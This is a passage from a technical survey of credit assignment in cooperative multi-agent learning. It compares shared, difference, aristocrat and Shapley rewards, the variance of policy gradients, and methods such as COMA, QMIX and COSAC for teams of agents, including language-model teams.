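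AUᵢ = W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ_b pᵢ(b) W(b, a₋ᵢ)

The Shapley value comes from the branch of game theory that studies how to divide what a group earns together. Imagine that the agents join the system one at a time, and record how much agent i adds to W when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of joining:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

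Here S runs over every group of agents that excludes i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is the value of W when only S is present. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before agent i. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that single out this rule: agents that contribute equally receive equal credit, an agent that contributes nothing receives nothing, and the credits add up to the total.

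If all three agents are in zone A, whoever joins first adds 10 and the others add nothing. Each agent joins first in a third of the orders, so each receives 10/3, the same as under equal division. *MaxShapley* (2025) proves that the two rules agree in any problem like this one, where a covered region counts once.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 are in zone A. The table gives agent 3's reward for choosing each zone, with the aristocrat utility calculated as if agent 3 were equally likely to choose either.

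| Reward | Agent 3 in A (W = 10) | Agent 3 in B (W = 13) | Gain from moving to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Equal division, or Shapley | 3.33 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Difference (agent removed) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Aristocrat | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Equal division keeps all three agents in zone A. If agent 3 started in B, it would move to A and lower the total from 13 to 10. Under the other rewards, an agent that moves to B gains 3, the same amount the system gains.

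When another agent moves, an agent's shared reward can change while its difference reward stays the same. If agent 3 stays in A and agent 2 goes to B, agent 3's shared reward rises from 10 to 13, but its difference reward stays at 0.

The Shapley value fails here because its credits have to add up to W, so agents in A receive part of a value that the zone would have had without them. Difference rewards add up to 0 when everyone is in A and to 3 when one agent moves to B. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) notes that rules based on marginal contributions don't ensure that credits add up to the total value, but still guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Artificial agents' rewards are only numbers used in training, so they don't have to add up the way partners' shares of a real profit do.

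### What each reward requires

| Reward | Always aligned? | Adds up to W? | What the designer has to know or simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | No | W, sent to every agent |
| Equal division | No | Yes | How many agents share each item |
| Difference | Yes | No | W once more for each agent, with its action replaced |
| Aristocrat | Yes | No | W for each of the agent's possible actions, and how likely each action is |
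| Shapley | No | Yes | W for every possible group of agents |

Calculating exact Shapley values requires considering every possible group of agents. Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of language models, calls the full calculation intractable. It approximates each worker's Shapley value by removing only that worker, which reduces the credit to a difference reward. The planner that directs the workers receives a multiple of their average credit, with negative credits counted as zero.

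The aristocrat utility also takes a lot of computation when agents take many steps. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert calculate that an agent choosing among four moves at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million. Another problem is that an agent changes the probabilities that define this reward once it starts learning from it. The researchers instead averaged over the four moves available at the latest step, treating them as equally likely. This worked well but no better than the difference reward.

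The aristocrat utility did better on a problem with only one decision per agent. Tumer and Wolpert gave each of 100 agents control of one imperfect measuring device, and the agents had to choose a set of devices whose errors cancelled out. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps, agents with the aristocrat utility found the best sets. Agents with the shared reward did worse than a simple search that kept any random improvement. With 1,000 devices, the error under the aristocrat utility was about a twentieth of the search's error.

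A well-chosen default can give the difference reward some of the same advantage. Tumer and Agogino simulated rovers collecting tokens of different values, with many of the best tokens in one corner of a grid. Rovers rewarded for their own tokens crowded into that corner and did worse than rovers moving at random. Rovers given a shared reward did only slightly better. Difference rewards that removed the rover worked well, but with 100 rovers, a default that blended all the rover's possible moves worked clearly better.

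A smaller example by Tumer and colleagues shows how a difference reward works over several steps. Two agents have two moves each. Agent 2 can take a token worth 10 on its first move, or go the other way and take one worth 5 on its second. Agent 1 can reach only the larger token, on its second move. If each agent is rewarded for its own tokens, agent 2 takes the 10 and agent 1 gets nothing. The difference reward gives agent 2 nothing for the larger token, since agent 1 would have collected it anyway, and 5 for the smaller one. Agent 2 therefore takes the smaller token, and the total rises from 10 to 15.

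### A crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues compared three of these rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. Every week, each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with x people is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest, at about 2.2, when six people come. W is the sum of these values over the week. Six people every night would account for only 42 agents, so the best arrangement sends six to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh.

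Every agent kept an estimate of the reward from each night, adjusted it after each visit, and favoured nights with higher estimates. The researchers kept this learning rule the same and changed only the reward, using three versions: the night's value divided equally, the shared reward, and the difference reward with the agent removed. They averaged the learning curves over 50 runs.

In a typical run, agents with difference rewards had found the best arrangement by week 2,000, with an average W of 13.05, while agents with the shared reward had reached 6.01. The shared-reward agents eventually found the best arrangement too, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In another version, where only one night counted towards W, they took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as the agents with difference rewards.

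Equal division gave a W of only 3.25, and performance got worse as the agents learned. Each person's share of a night with x people is e^(−x/6), so anyone on a crowded night gains by moving to a quieter one. The agents spread out until there were about 24 on every night, too many for any night to be worth much. A seventh person joining a night of six lowers its value from 2.21 to 2.18, so under the difference reward that person receives −0.03. On the night with 132 people, one person more or fewer barely changes the value, so the people there have no reason to leave.

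The difference reward was also easier to supply. Each agent needed to know only the attendance on its own night, while the shared reward required knowing the attendance on all seven nights. When the researchers added more agents, performance fell under the shared reward but hardly changed under the difference reward.

### Routing and Braess's paradox

Adding a link to a network can make it slower when each traveller routes selfishly. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this effect, called Braess's paradox, with six travellers and two routes between two towns. Each route has one road with a delay of 10x and another with a delay of 50 + x, where x is the number of people using that road. With three travellers on each route, everyone's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83.

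A new road with cost 10 + x then connects the two routes, so that a traveller can use both of the 10x roads. The first person to switch lowers their own cost from 83 to 81 but raises the combined cost of the other five by 28. Others have the same incentive, and the travellers settle with two on each of the three paths, where everyone has a cost of 92. A reward based on the total cost would have included the increase of 28 as well as the reduction of 2.

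Wolpert and Tumer tested this idea on four simulated computer networks, the largest with eighteen routers. They compared the learning routers with an idealised shortest-path method, in which each router had access to the current load across the whole network and sent its packets along the path with the lowest cost for those packets. The learning routers had less information, and each estimated its reward for a decision from the most similar situation in its past. The reward was a difference reward for a group, defined as the change in the network's total cost if all traffic with the same destination were removed.

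The table gives the average cost per packet for one level of traffic on each network.

| Network | Shortest path, before and after new links | Learning routers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bootes | 8.07 → 10.40 | 8.07 → 7.88 |
| Hex | 72.00 → 87.37 | 72.25 → 73.41 |
| Butterfly | 123.3 → 133.3 | 124.0 → 122.5 |
| Ray | 165.4 → 197.7 | 166.0 → 165.6 |

New links raised the average cost in 18 of the 26 combinations of network, traffic and cost function under shortest-path routing, and in 5 of the 26 under the learning routers. The largest increases were about 31% and 7%, respectively.

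However, to imitate a better learning algorithm, Wolpert and Tumer let a version that knew every router's load make half of the decisions. Without this help, the learning routers did worse than shortest-path routing on the Ray network, where routers had the most choices. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the reward was a good target than that routers could learn to reach it on their own.

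### Where difference rewards fail

A difference reward needs the value of W in a situation that didn't happen. In the bar problem a formula gives this value, but in many other systems the designer has to rerun a simulation for each agent. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, did this with four hand crews, two bulldozer crews and two aircraft fighting a simulated fire. At every step, the simulator replayed the fire's spread without one agent's water or firebreak, and that agent's reward was the amount of burning it had prevented.

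The researcher trained the agents with eight random seeds per reward, using the same learning algorithm, and scored them on 30 new fires by how long cells burned, so lower scores are better. The score was 26.6% with the shared reward, 24.7% with a reward for treating cells in or beside the fire, and 20.9% with the difference reward. The difference reward did better than both others for every seed.

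The replay had to use the same random events as the original. When Moghaddasi used different random events in the two, the variance of the difference rewards rose 934-fold, and 46.9% of them were negative, although fighting the fire could never make it worse. Each replay also covered only one step, so an agent got no reward for building a firebreak that stopped the fire later. The proof of alignment is also limited to one step, because the state of the fire depends on what the agent did earlier.

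If no one can rerun the system, the agents can learn to estimate the counterfactual. Moghaddasi tried a neural network that predicted the team's return for each action an agent might take. The resulting score was 27.0%, no better than with the shared reward. The network predicted returns well, but in the four cases Moghaddasi checked, it gave individual actions 9 to 42 times too much credit.

Sometimes the designer can observe W but doesn't know its formula. The method in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) learns the reward function from experience and uses it to calculate difference rewards. In two test environments, this worked better than learning to predict long-run returns. The difference rewards stayed largely accurate when the researchers added ordinary random noise to the reward values, but became wrong when they blanked out some values.

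Teams of language models are easier to rerun because they communicate in text. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that a rerun from any point is exact if the record contains everything the agents use. It also warns that removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than the value of a particular decision, partly because later agents then see different text.

Some agents cannot be removed to measure their contribution. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which a Thinker reasons about a mathematics problem and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's reward was the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. Without the Solver there would be no answer to score, so the Solver learned from a combination of the team and solo scores. Compared with a shared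 reward, this method raised accuracy on one standard test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four base models. On a set of competition problems, the change ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. The method also needed extra scoring runs, so the comparison did not use equal amounts of computation.

Difference rewards can mislead when agents react to each other. Suppose a follower always goes to the bar on the same night as its leader. Together they are worth 10 on Friday and 6 on Saturday, while the follower alone would be worth 9 on Friday and 1 on Saturday. The leader's reward is the value of both agents minus the value of the follower alone, which is 1 on Friday and 5 on Saturday, so the leader learns to choose Saturday, the worse night. The proof of alignment doesn't apply because the leader's choice changes the subtracted term by determining which night the follower goes.

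Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a harder version, with two followers for each leader and payoffs chosen to make difference rewards fail. Leaders that learned from their own difference rewards drove W to its minimum. Assigning agents to random groups of three and calculating rewards by removing the whole group did little better. After 500 weeks, the researchers regrouped the agents by how closely their past choices matched, and W rose quickly to its maximum. In the two-person example, removing the follower along with the leader gives rewards of 10 and 6, which favor Friday.

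Regrouping doesn't help when several agents must change their behaviour at once. Suppose zone B counts only if two agents cover it. With all three agents in A, the total is 10, and it stays at 10 if one moves to B. Neither the shared reward nor the difference reward gives any agent a reason to move, although two agents moving together would raise the total to 13.

Moghaddasi describes a remedy called D++, which adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the team's score changes. With one copy, an agent alone in B would receive 3, because a second agent there would make the zone count. This gives an agent a reason to go to B before anyone else does. But the reward is no longer strictly aligned, since the agent receives it for a move that has not yet changed W.

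## Noise from the other agents and ways to reduce it

An agent in training has to estimate the slope of W from the rewards that follow its own actions. When the reward is shared, it also depends on what every other agent did. Even a reward perfectly aligned with W can therefore mislead the agent at most individual steps.

### The gradient under a shared reward

The expected value of W is a sum over all joint actions, J = Σ π₁(a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ) × W(a₁, …, aₙ). Only the factor πᵢ depends on agent i's weights θᵢ, and the slope of πᵢ equals πᵢ times the slope of its logarithm. This gives the policy gradient:

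∂J/∂θᵢ = E[ W · ∂ log πᵢ(aᵢ)/∂θᵢ ]

The second factor, the score, is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The agent can act, receive W, multiply it by the score and update its parameters by the result. The average of these updates is exactly the gradient. In longer episodes, the return from each time step onwards replaces W.

The individual steps vary widely. If both agents in the two-agent game cooperate half the time, agent 1's score is 2 after cooperating and −2 after defecting. The table gives agent 1's estimate of the slope after each outcome, using the total payoff and the total minus each of two baselines.

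| Signal for agent 1 | Both cooperate | Only agent 1 cooperates | Only agent 2 cooperates | Both defect | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 16 | 12 | −12 | −8 | 2 | 148 |
| Total minus 6, its overall average | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total minus its average over agent 1's two actions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three signals average 2, the correct slope, but with the raw total, no single estimate is close to 2, and half have the wrong sign. The baselines don't change the average because the score averages zero: Σ πᵢ(a) · ∂ log πᵢ(a)/∂θᵢ = Σ ∂πᵢ(a)/∂θᵢ, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes sum to zero. A baseline may depend on anything except the agent's own action.

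In the second row, all the remaining variance comes from agent 2. Now suppose that n agents play and each adds 2 points to the total by cooperating. The variance is 4(n − 1) with the overall average as the baseline. For 101 agents, the standard deviation is 20, ten times the slope that each agent estimates.

### How fast the signal fades

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave an example where the chance of a useful step falls exponentially. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and all of them receive 1 if everyone chose 1 and nothing otherwise. A single sample gives a step of zero unless all N chose 1, so the chance of a step in the right direction is 0.5^N. That is one in four for two agents and one in 1,024 for ten. (The published proposition has a broader reward, paid whenever all the actions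 match, but the true gradient would then be zero at even odds. The proof uses the narrower one.)

The variance in this example falls as N grows, because nearly every sample is zero. But the average step shrinks faster than its standard deviation, from 0.58 of it with two agents to 0.03 with ten. The rarity of the reward is also part of the problem. Even an exact comparison of an agent's two actions, with the others' actions held fixed, would only double that agent's chance of a useful step, because its choice matters only when the other N − 1 agents all choose 1.

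A bound by Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, applies more generally. They compared two estimates of an agent's gradient. One multiplies the score by the value of the agents' joint action, and the other by the value of the agent's own action, averaged over what the others might do. The first has a higher variance, by at most

(n − 1)(εBᵢ)² / (1 − γ²)

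where Bᵢ is the largest possible size of agent i's score and ε is the most that any one agent's action can change the value relative to that agent's average action. In the n-agent game above, Bᵢ is 2, ε is 1 and there is only one step, so γ drops out. The bound is then 4(n − 1), exactly the excess variance in that game. In other games the excess can be smaller, for example when most agents have little influence on the outcome.

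### Counterfactual baselines and value decomposition

To reduce the noise from other agents, Lowe and colleagues gave each agent a critic, a second network that estimates the return, and let it see every agent's actions during training. Each agent's policy still uses only what that agent observes. In one test, a speaker knew which of three coloured landmarks a listener should go to. The speaker's reward fell whenever the listener went the wrong way, even if the speaker had sent the right symbol. Under standard methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. With the new critics, it reached the right landmark in 84% of episodes, compared with 32% for the same learning method with critics that saw only their own agent's observations and actions.

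Foerster and colleagues used a central critic to calculate a baseline in COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (2018). The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return when the agents take joint action a in state s. Agent i's signal is then

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

COMA uses the aristocrat utility with a learned estimate in place of W (the last row of the table above). It needs a set of actions small enough to average over and a critic that is accurate across joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

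Kuba and colleagues proved that with an exact critic, COMA's baseline removes the factor n − 1 from the bound. The remaining noise comes from the agent's own exploration and is large if, for instance, one agent's action can undo everyone else's mistakes. They also derived the baseline that minimizes variance, which weights each action by its probability times the squared size of its score. In their example, an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. Replacing COMA's baseline of 11.7 with the best one, about 43.7, lowers the variance from 1,015 to 673. When they added a version of this baseline that takes less computation to an existing method, the variability of the gradient's size fell by two thirds on one task in the video game StarCraft II, but by only 9% on a simulated robot controlled by six agents.

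In value decomposition, the agents learn how valuable each action is and choose the one with the highest value, so they don't need a policy gradient. Value-decomposition networks (VDN, 2017) assume that the team's value is a sum, Q = Q₁ + … + Qₙ, where Qᵢ depends only on agent i's observations and action. QMIX (2018) allows any combination in which Q never falls when one of the Qᵢ rises. Under either assumption, if each agent i chooses the action with the highest Qᵢ, the joint action also has the highest Q.

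In the two-agent game, the total payoff satisfies both assumptions because cooperating always adds 2. Cooperating adds 11 to the Nash product if the other agent cooperates and 1 if it defects. VDN can't represent this because the two changes differ, but QMIX can because both are positive. The minimum payoff violates both assumptions, since cooperating raises it from 1 to 4 if the other agent cooperates but lowers it from 2 to 1 if the other agent defects. A designer who chooses the minimum to protect the worst-off agent may therefore have to give up both methods.

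In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022), Yu, Velu and colleagues found that a much simpler method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), usually matched or beat these specialised ones on StarCraft tasks. PPO is a standard single-agent algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained every agent on the team's reward, with a critic that estimated only the value of the current state. This baseline, like the one in the second row of the table, left the other agents' randomness in each agent's signal. The method probably worked well anyway because a fast simulator lets the learner average over many games, which reduces the noise without identifying who contributed what. Some noise remained, as Kuba and colleagues showed by improving this method, among others, with a better baseline.

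### One graded answer, several agents

Language-model teams are slower to run, so averaging over many runs takes longer, and their feedback is often sparser. In a routed system, several agents each write an answer, a router selects one, and only that answer receives a grade. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) compares three ways to train the agents: give every agent the grade, give it only to the selected agent ("winner-take-all"), or estimate each agent's contribution.

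In the paper's example, the router selects agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer gives a reward of 1. Agent 1's contribution is the expected reward minus the reward the system would receive if agent 2 were the only agent.

| Who is correct | Shared reward, on average | Winner-take-all reward for agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward displaced from agent 2 |
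|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, the winner-take-all reward equals agent 1's contribution plus what it displaces. When both agents are correct, agent 1 adds nothing but still receives 0.8. When only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 lowers the system's outcome by 0.8 but receives no penalty.

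This carries over to the gradient. Let Uⱼ be the expected reward that agent j earns from being selected, so that J is the sum of all the Uⱼ. The average winner-take-all step for agent i is

∂Uᵢ/∂θᵢ = ∂J/∂θᵢ − ∂(Σ_{j≠i} Uⱼ)/∂θᵢ

The last term is the bias. When an agent makes its answers more attractive to the router, the router selects it more often and the others less often. Winner-take-all leaves out the reward the others would have received from those selections, so each agent has a private payoff instead of the team's shared objective. The bias disappears if the router's choice doesn't depend on the content of the answers, because then no agent can get selected more often by changing its answers.

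The table also shows why one number can't describe an agent's contribution. When both agents are correct, either would earn 1 alone, but adding the other earns nothing more. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that a single number per agent can account for the value of every group only if the agents don't interact. Otherwise each agent's contribution depends on which other agents are present, and the Shapley value is only an average of these contributions. They also describe an alternative to removing an agent, which is to keep it and average over all the answers it might have written. This works for pipelines that would stop if an agent were removed.

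All the valid contribution signals have the same average gradient as the shared reward, so they can help only by being less noisy. Write such a signal as the expected reward given all the answers, minus a baseline β, plus random error ζ. Its gradient variance then splits into three parts:

variance = irreducible part + E[ω(β − B*)²] + E[ωζ²]

Here ω is the squared size of the score, and B* is the best baseline that uses only the other agents' answers. The second part measures how far the chosen baseline is from B*. The third part is noise in the signal itself, which includes randomness from the router under a shared reward and estimation error under a contribution signal. In the first table of this section, ω is 4, the first and third parts are zero, and B* is 7 when agent 2 cooperates and 5 when it defects. The raw total has a baseline of 0, so its variance is 4 × (49 + 25)/2 = 148. A constant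 baseline of 6 reduces the variance to 4 × 1 = 4.

Ben-Gal and Tong tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Llama models with 3 billion parameters. To estimate what would happen without an agent, they had to predict the grades of answers the router didn't select. Their first estimator corrected its predictions using the observed grades, dividing each correction by the router's probability of selecting that answer. Early in training, the resulting signal was 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward, measured by the mean squared update. Later it was 15.4 times as noisy, because the router had become confident and some of the probabilities were tiny. The exact contribution was much less noisy than the shared reward, so the extra noise came from the estimate, as the third term predicts.

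A hybrid signal predicted whether an answer was right from how many other answers to the problem ended in the same number. Whether it reduced noise depended on the training recipe. GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples a group of answers, compares each answer's reward with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, the hybrid was 0.73 times as noisy as the shared reward, but with it the hybrid was 1.92 times as noisy.

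In a team of three agents, less noisy training signals did not improve accuracy more than the shared reward did. Over seven training runs per signal, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the first estimator, and these gains were not statistically distinguishable. All four preregistered predictions about training failed. With only three agents, the shared reward was 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid, a small difference.

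With nine agents there was more noise to remove. The researchers used a router that picked agents at random, so each agent's probability stayed at 1/9. They returned to the first estimator, with agreement between answers as its predictor. Before training, the estimator's noise for one of the roles was 0.41 times that of the shared reward with three agents and 0.09 times with nine. Three of the nine agents stayed untrained. The other six were three copies of each of two agents. Each copy saw the same problems and grades but learned from a different signal. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

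| Learning rate (millionths) | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 10 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 20 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 40 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 80 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

At the three lowest learning rates, which the researchers had chosen in advance for the main test, the copy trained on contributions beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. The best learning rate for training on contributions was also twice the best rate for training on the shared reward. At the higher rate, 4 of the 10 copies trained on the shared reward ended more than 5 points below where they started, compared with none of those trained on contributions.

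The advantage over winner-take-all is less certain, appearing in 21 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.071). The random router had removed winner-take-all's bias, so this test compared two unbiased signals with different amounts of noise. In eight small systems where the researchers could calculate the gradients exactly, winner-take-all finished below the shared reward every time. They did not detect its bias statistically in the language models. The nine-agent test is good evidence that noise slows learning in larger teams, but it does not show how the three signals would compare when a router judges the answers.

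### Borrowing a direction from an engineering model

For some systems, engineers know roughly what an efficient state looks like. Queueing theory gives balanced loads for a set of servers, and power engineers can calculate the cheapest way to divide demand among generators. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) adds this knowledge to the gradient.

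Let x be the state of the system, such as the load on every server, and x̃ the reference state from the engineering model. The average of ½‖x − x̃‖², written G, measures how far the system is from the reference. Agent i then follows

(1 − λ) ∂J/∂θᵢ − λ ∂G/∂θᵢ

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the guidance. (Yang and Liu write it as α, which is not the altruism weight.) The second term multiplies the agent's score by (x − x̃)·zᵢ, where zᵢ says how its action changes each part of the state. If a server has 9 tasks and the reference is 6, an action that adds one task there has a coefficient of (9 − 6) × 1 = 3, and the step makes that action less likely. The agent needs to know about the servers it affects, and the random choices of agents elsewhere drop out.

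The method assumes that each part of the state can change only by a limited amount in one step, however many agents there are. It also assumes that the reference doesn't depend on the agents' policies, and that moving towards the reference always improves the objective, even if the system can't reach it. Given these assumptions and sufficiently flexible policies, Yang and Liu prove that the extra term doesn't change the points where learning can stop. They also prove that with the best λ, the variance stays bounded as the number of agents grows.

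That best λ approaches 1 in large systems, so the agents learn almost entirely from the engineering model. In practice, the researchers fixed λ at 0.9 for 100 agents or more, which leaves a hundredth of the shared reward's variance. This remainder still grows with the number of agents. In a simple congestion game, the variance of the ordinary gradient rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, while that of the guidance term levelled off at about 2. With λ at 0.9, the ordinary gradient would still contribute a variance of about 57 at 1,500 agents.

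In a simulation of cloud computing, each agent sent incoming jobs to servers. With two agents, the guided agents did about as well as PPO with a shared reward. With ten, their best reward was −9.7, compared with −29.4 for PPO with a central critic and −28.7 for PPO with separate critics, even though PPO trained for two and a half times as many episodes. PPO failed to learn at larger scales, so the researchers compared the guided agents with hand-designed controllers. With 1,500 agents, the guided agents scored −10.41, a central dispatcher that could see every server scored −10.66, and random assignment scored −29.01. The dispatcher did better with 100 agents or fewer. In a second task, with 1,500 generators, the guided agents scored −13.8 and two standard control schemes scored about −18. In both tasks, the guided agents came within 10% of their final reward in fewer than ten episodes on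 average.

The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the reference described good operation to the guided agents, while the PPO agents had to discover it themselves. With 50 agents, a weight of 0.2 led to slower learning but a slightly better final reward than 0.8, which suggests that the reference is imperfect.

### Agents that answer in turn

Many language-model teams work in sequence, and each agent reads what the earlier ones wrote. An agent then affects the result both through its own contribution and through what it leads later agents to do. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, give agent k the credit

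E[W | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[W | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

which is how much the expected outcome changed when the agent acted, with later agents' reactions included. The earlier example of a leader and a follower choosing a night at the bar shows the difference. Together they are worth 10 on Friday and 6 on Saturday. If the leader is equally likely to choose either, this credit is 2 for Friday and −2 for Saturday, so the leader learns to choose the better night, unlike under the difference reward.

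COSAC estimates the credit without extra grading. It fits a regression to a batch of results, treating the team's reward as a sum with one term per agent, as VDN does. It then reruns the later agents from the recorded point several times and scores these continuations with the fitted regression. The continuations still take computation.

In the main test, the researchers trained four Qwen models, with 0.6 billion parameters each, on ten multiple-choice science questions. Each agent saw the reasoning and choices of those before it. The researchers varied the reward, from rewarding correct consensus to rewarding individual correctness. They compared COSAC with three other methods, the simplest of which gave every agent the shared reward. The table gives the average final reward.

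| What the team was rewarded for | Shared reward | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| An equal mixture | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness | 0.922 | 0.903 |

Under the consensus reward, COSAC also had the highest average reward over training, and its shortfall from a perfect score was 17% smaller than under the shared reward. Under individual correctness, COSAC learned slightly faster but finished lower, with overlapping error bars. The test used only ten questions, and the researchers had picked ones where the agents initially disagreed and had room to improve. On ten programming tasks, COSAC reduced the average shortfall by 61%, but one task accounted for 81% of the gain, and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs.

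Deshmukh and colleagues also tested the method on simple games with known rewards. The shared reward did slightly better with two agents, but COSAC did better as teams grew to ten. Another game gave two agents a reward of 1 if their choices were both odd or both even and −1 otherwise, which a sum of separate terms for each agent can't describe. COSAC's shortfall over training in this game was 0.144, worse than the shared reward's 0.104. Adding a term for each pair of actions reduced it to 0.084. A wrong assumption about how contributions combine can therefore hurt learning more than the reduction in noise helps.

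### When estimating contributions is worth the cost

Averaging over more runs is an alternative to estimating each agent's contribution. Suppose measuring one agent's contribution takes one extra run, so that n agents need n extra runs for every ordinary one. In the n-agent game at the start of this section, these measurements remove the noise completely. Using the extra runs for ordinary play instead would reduce the variance from 4(n − 1) to 4(n − 1)/(n + 1), which stays below 4 however many agents there are. Measuring contributions is still better, and its advantage grows when each estimate takes less computation than a full run, as with COSAC's fitted formula or when a designer can restart a run partway through.

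*The Trace Is the State* reports a clear gain from restarting in a team of only two agents, one that plans a solution and one that writes it out. For each problem, the method sampled two plans and continued each of them four times, which took 10 messages, compared with 16 for eight separate runs. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 82.8%, against 74.5% when both agents learned from one team score. Restarting can therefore help a small team if an agent's choice makes a large difference and a fair comparison takes little computation.

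In a ten-agent chain, the first agent's choice of message made little difference for the same method to measure. When the researchers split the continuations into two halves and ranked the alternative messages separately in each, the rankings had a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.64 in the two-agent chain. The standard deviation of the noise in each message's estimated value was about 50% larger than in the two-agent chain, while that of the real differences between messages was only about a fifth as large. Extra runs would be more useful at a point where the team's decisions matter than on an agent like this.

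Which method seems most efficient also depends on which resource is scarce. Deshmukh and colleagues allowed every method the same number of reward evaluations in their simple games, and restarting did worst because each comparison used up some of those evaluations. If grading takes almost no resources, as when a program checks a number, token count is the better measure of efficiency. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, does not rank methods across papers because their models, data and budgets differ too much. Only 9 of the 27 papers on agents that Zhang audited reported repeated training runs.

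Some improvements take almost no extra computation. Zhang's method, Dr. MAS, standardises each agent's rewards using that agent's own average and spread instead of the whole team's. This raised scores on mathematics problems by 5.6 points, and training remained stable where the usual version diverged. A designer with a few agents and runs that take little compute has good reason to begin with such improvements, using a shared reward, a simple baseline and larger batches. Contribution estimates justify their extra computation when the other agents account for most of the noise and the designer has a reliable way to compare an agent's action with its alternatives.

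## How agents with a common objective change each other's learning

Even an exact gradient gives an agent the right direction only for the other agents' current policies, and those policies change as the agents learn.

### How one agent's gradient depends on another's policy

The welfare function determines how strong this dependence is. The table shows three shared rewards for the two-agent game, where x and y are the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate.

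| Shared reward | Expected value | Agent 1's gradient | Change in the gradient if y rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 + 2x + 2y | 2 | 0 |
| Nash product | 4 + x + y + 10xy | 1 + 10y | +1 |
| Minimum | 2 − x − y + 4xy | 4y − 1 | +0.4 |

Under the sum, agent 1 can ignore agent 2's policy. Under the Nash product, agent 2's policy affects how fast agent 1 learns to cooperate, but not whether it does. Under the minimum, agent 2's policy also determines the direction in which agent 1 learns. If agent 2's policy moves from 0.2 to 0.3, crossing the threshold of one quarter found earlier, agent 1's gradient changes from −0.2 to +0.2.

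Agent 1's policy affects agent 2 in the same way, so each agent can reverse the direction of the other's learning. For example, let the agents learn from the minimum, with steps of one tenth of the gradient, when agent 1 starts out cooperating with probability x = 0.1 and agent 2 with probability y = 0.5. Agent 1's probability rises to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.34. Agent 2's probability first falls to 0.44 and 0.42, because agent 1 rarely cooperates. By the third step, agent 1 cooperates often enough that agent 2's probability rises to 0.43. Both end at full cooperation. The two gradients add up to 4(x + y) − 2, so the outcome depends on whether the two starting probabilities add up to more than one half.

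The same calculation works for any number of agents and states. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, write the value of agent i's action as an average over what the others might do:

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is agent i's expected return when the agents take a joint action in state s, and the sum runs over the other agents' possible actions. The gradient with respect to the probability of action aᵢ in state s is then

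d(s) · Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) / (1 − γ)

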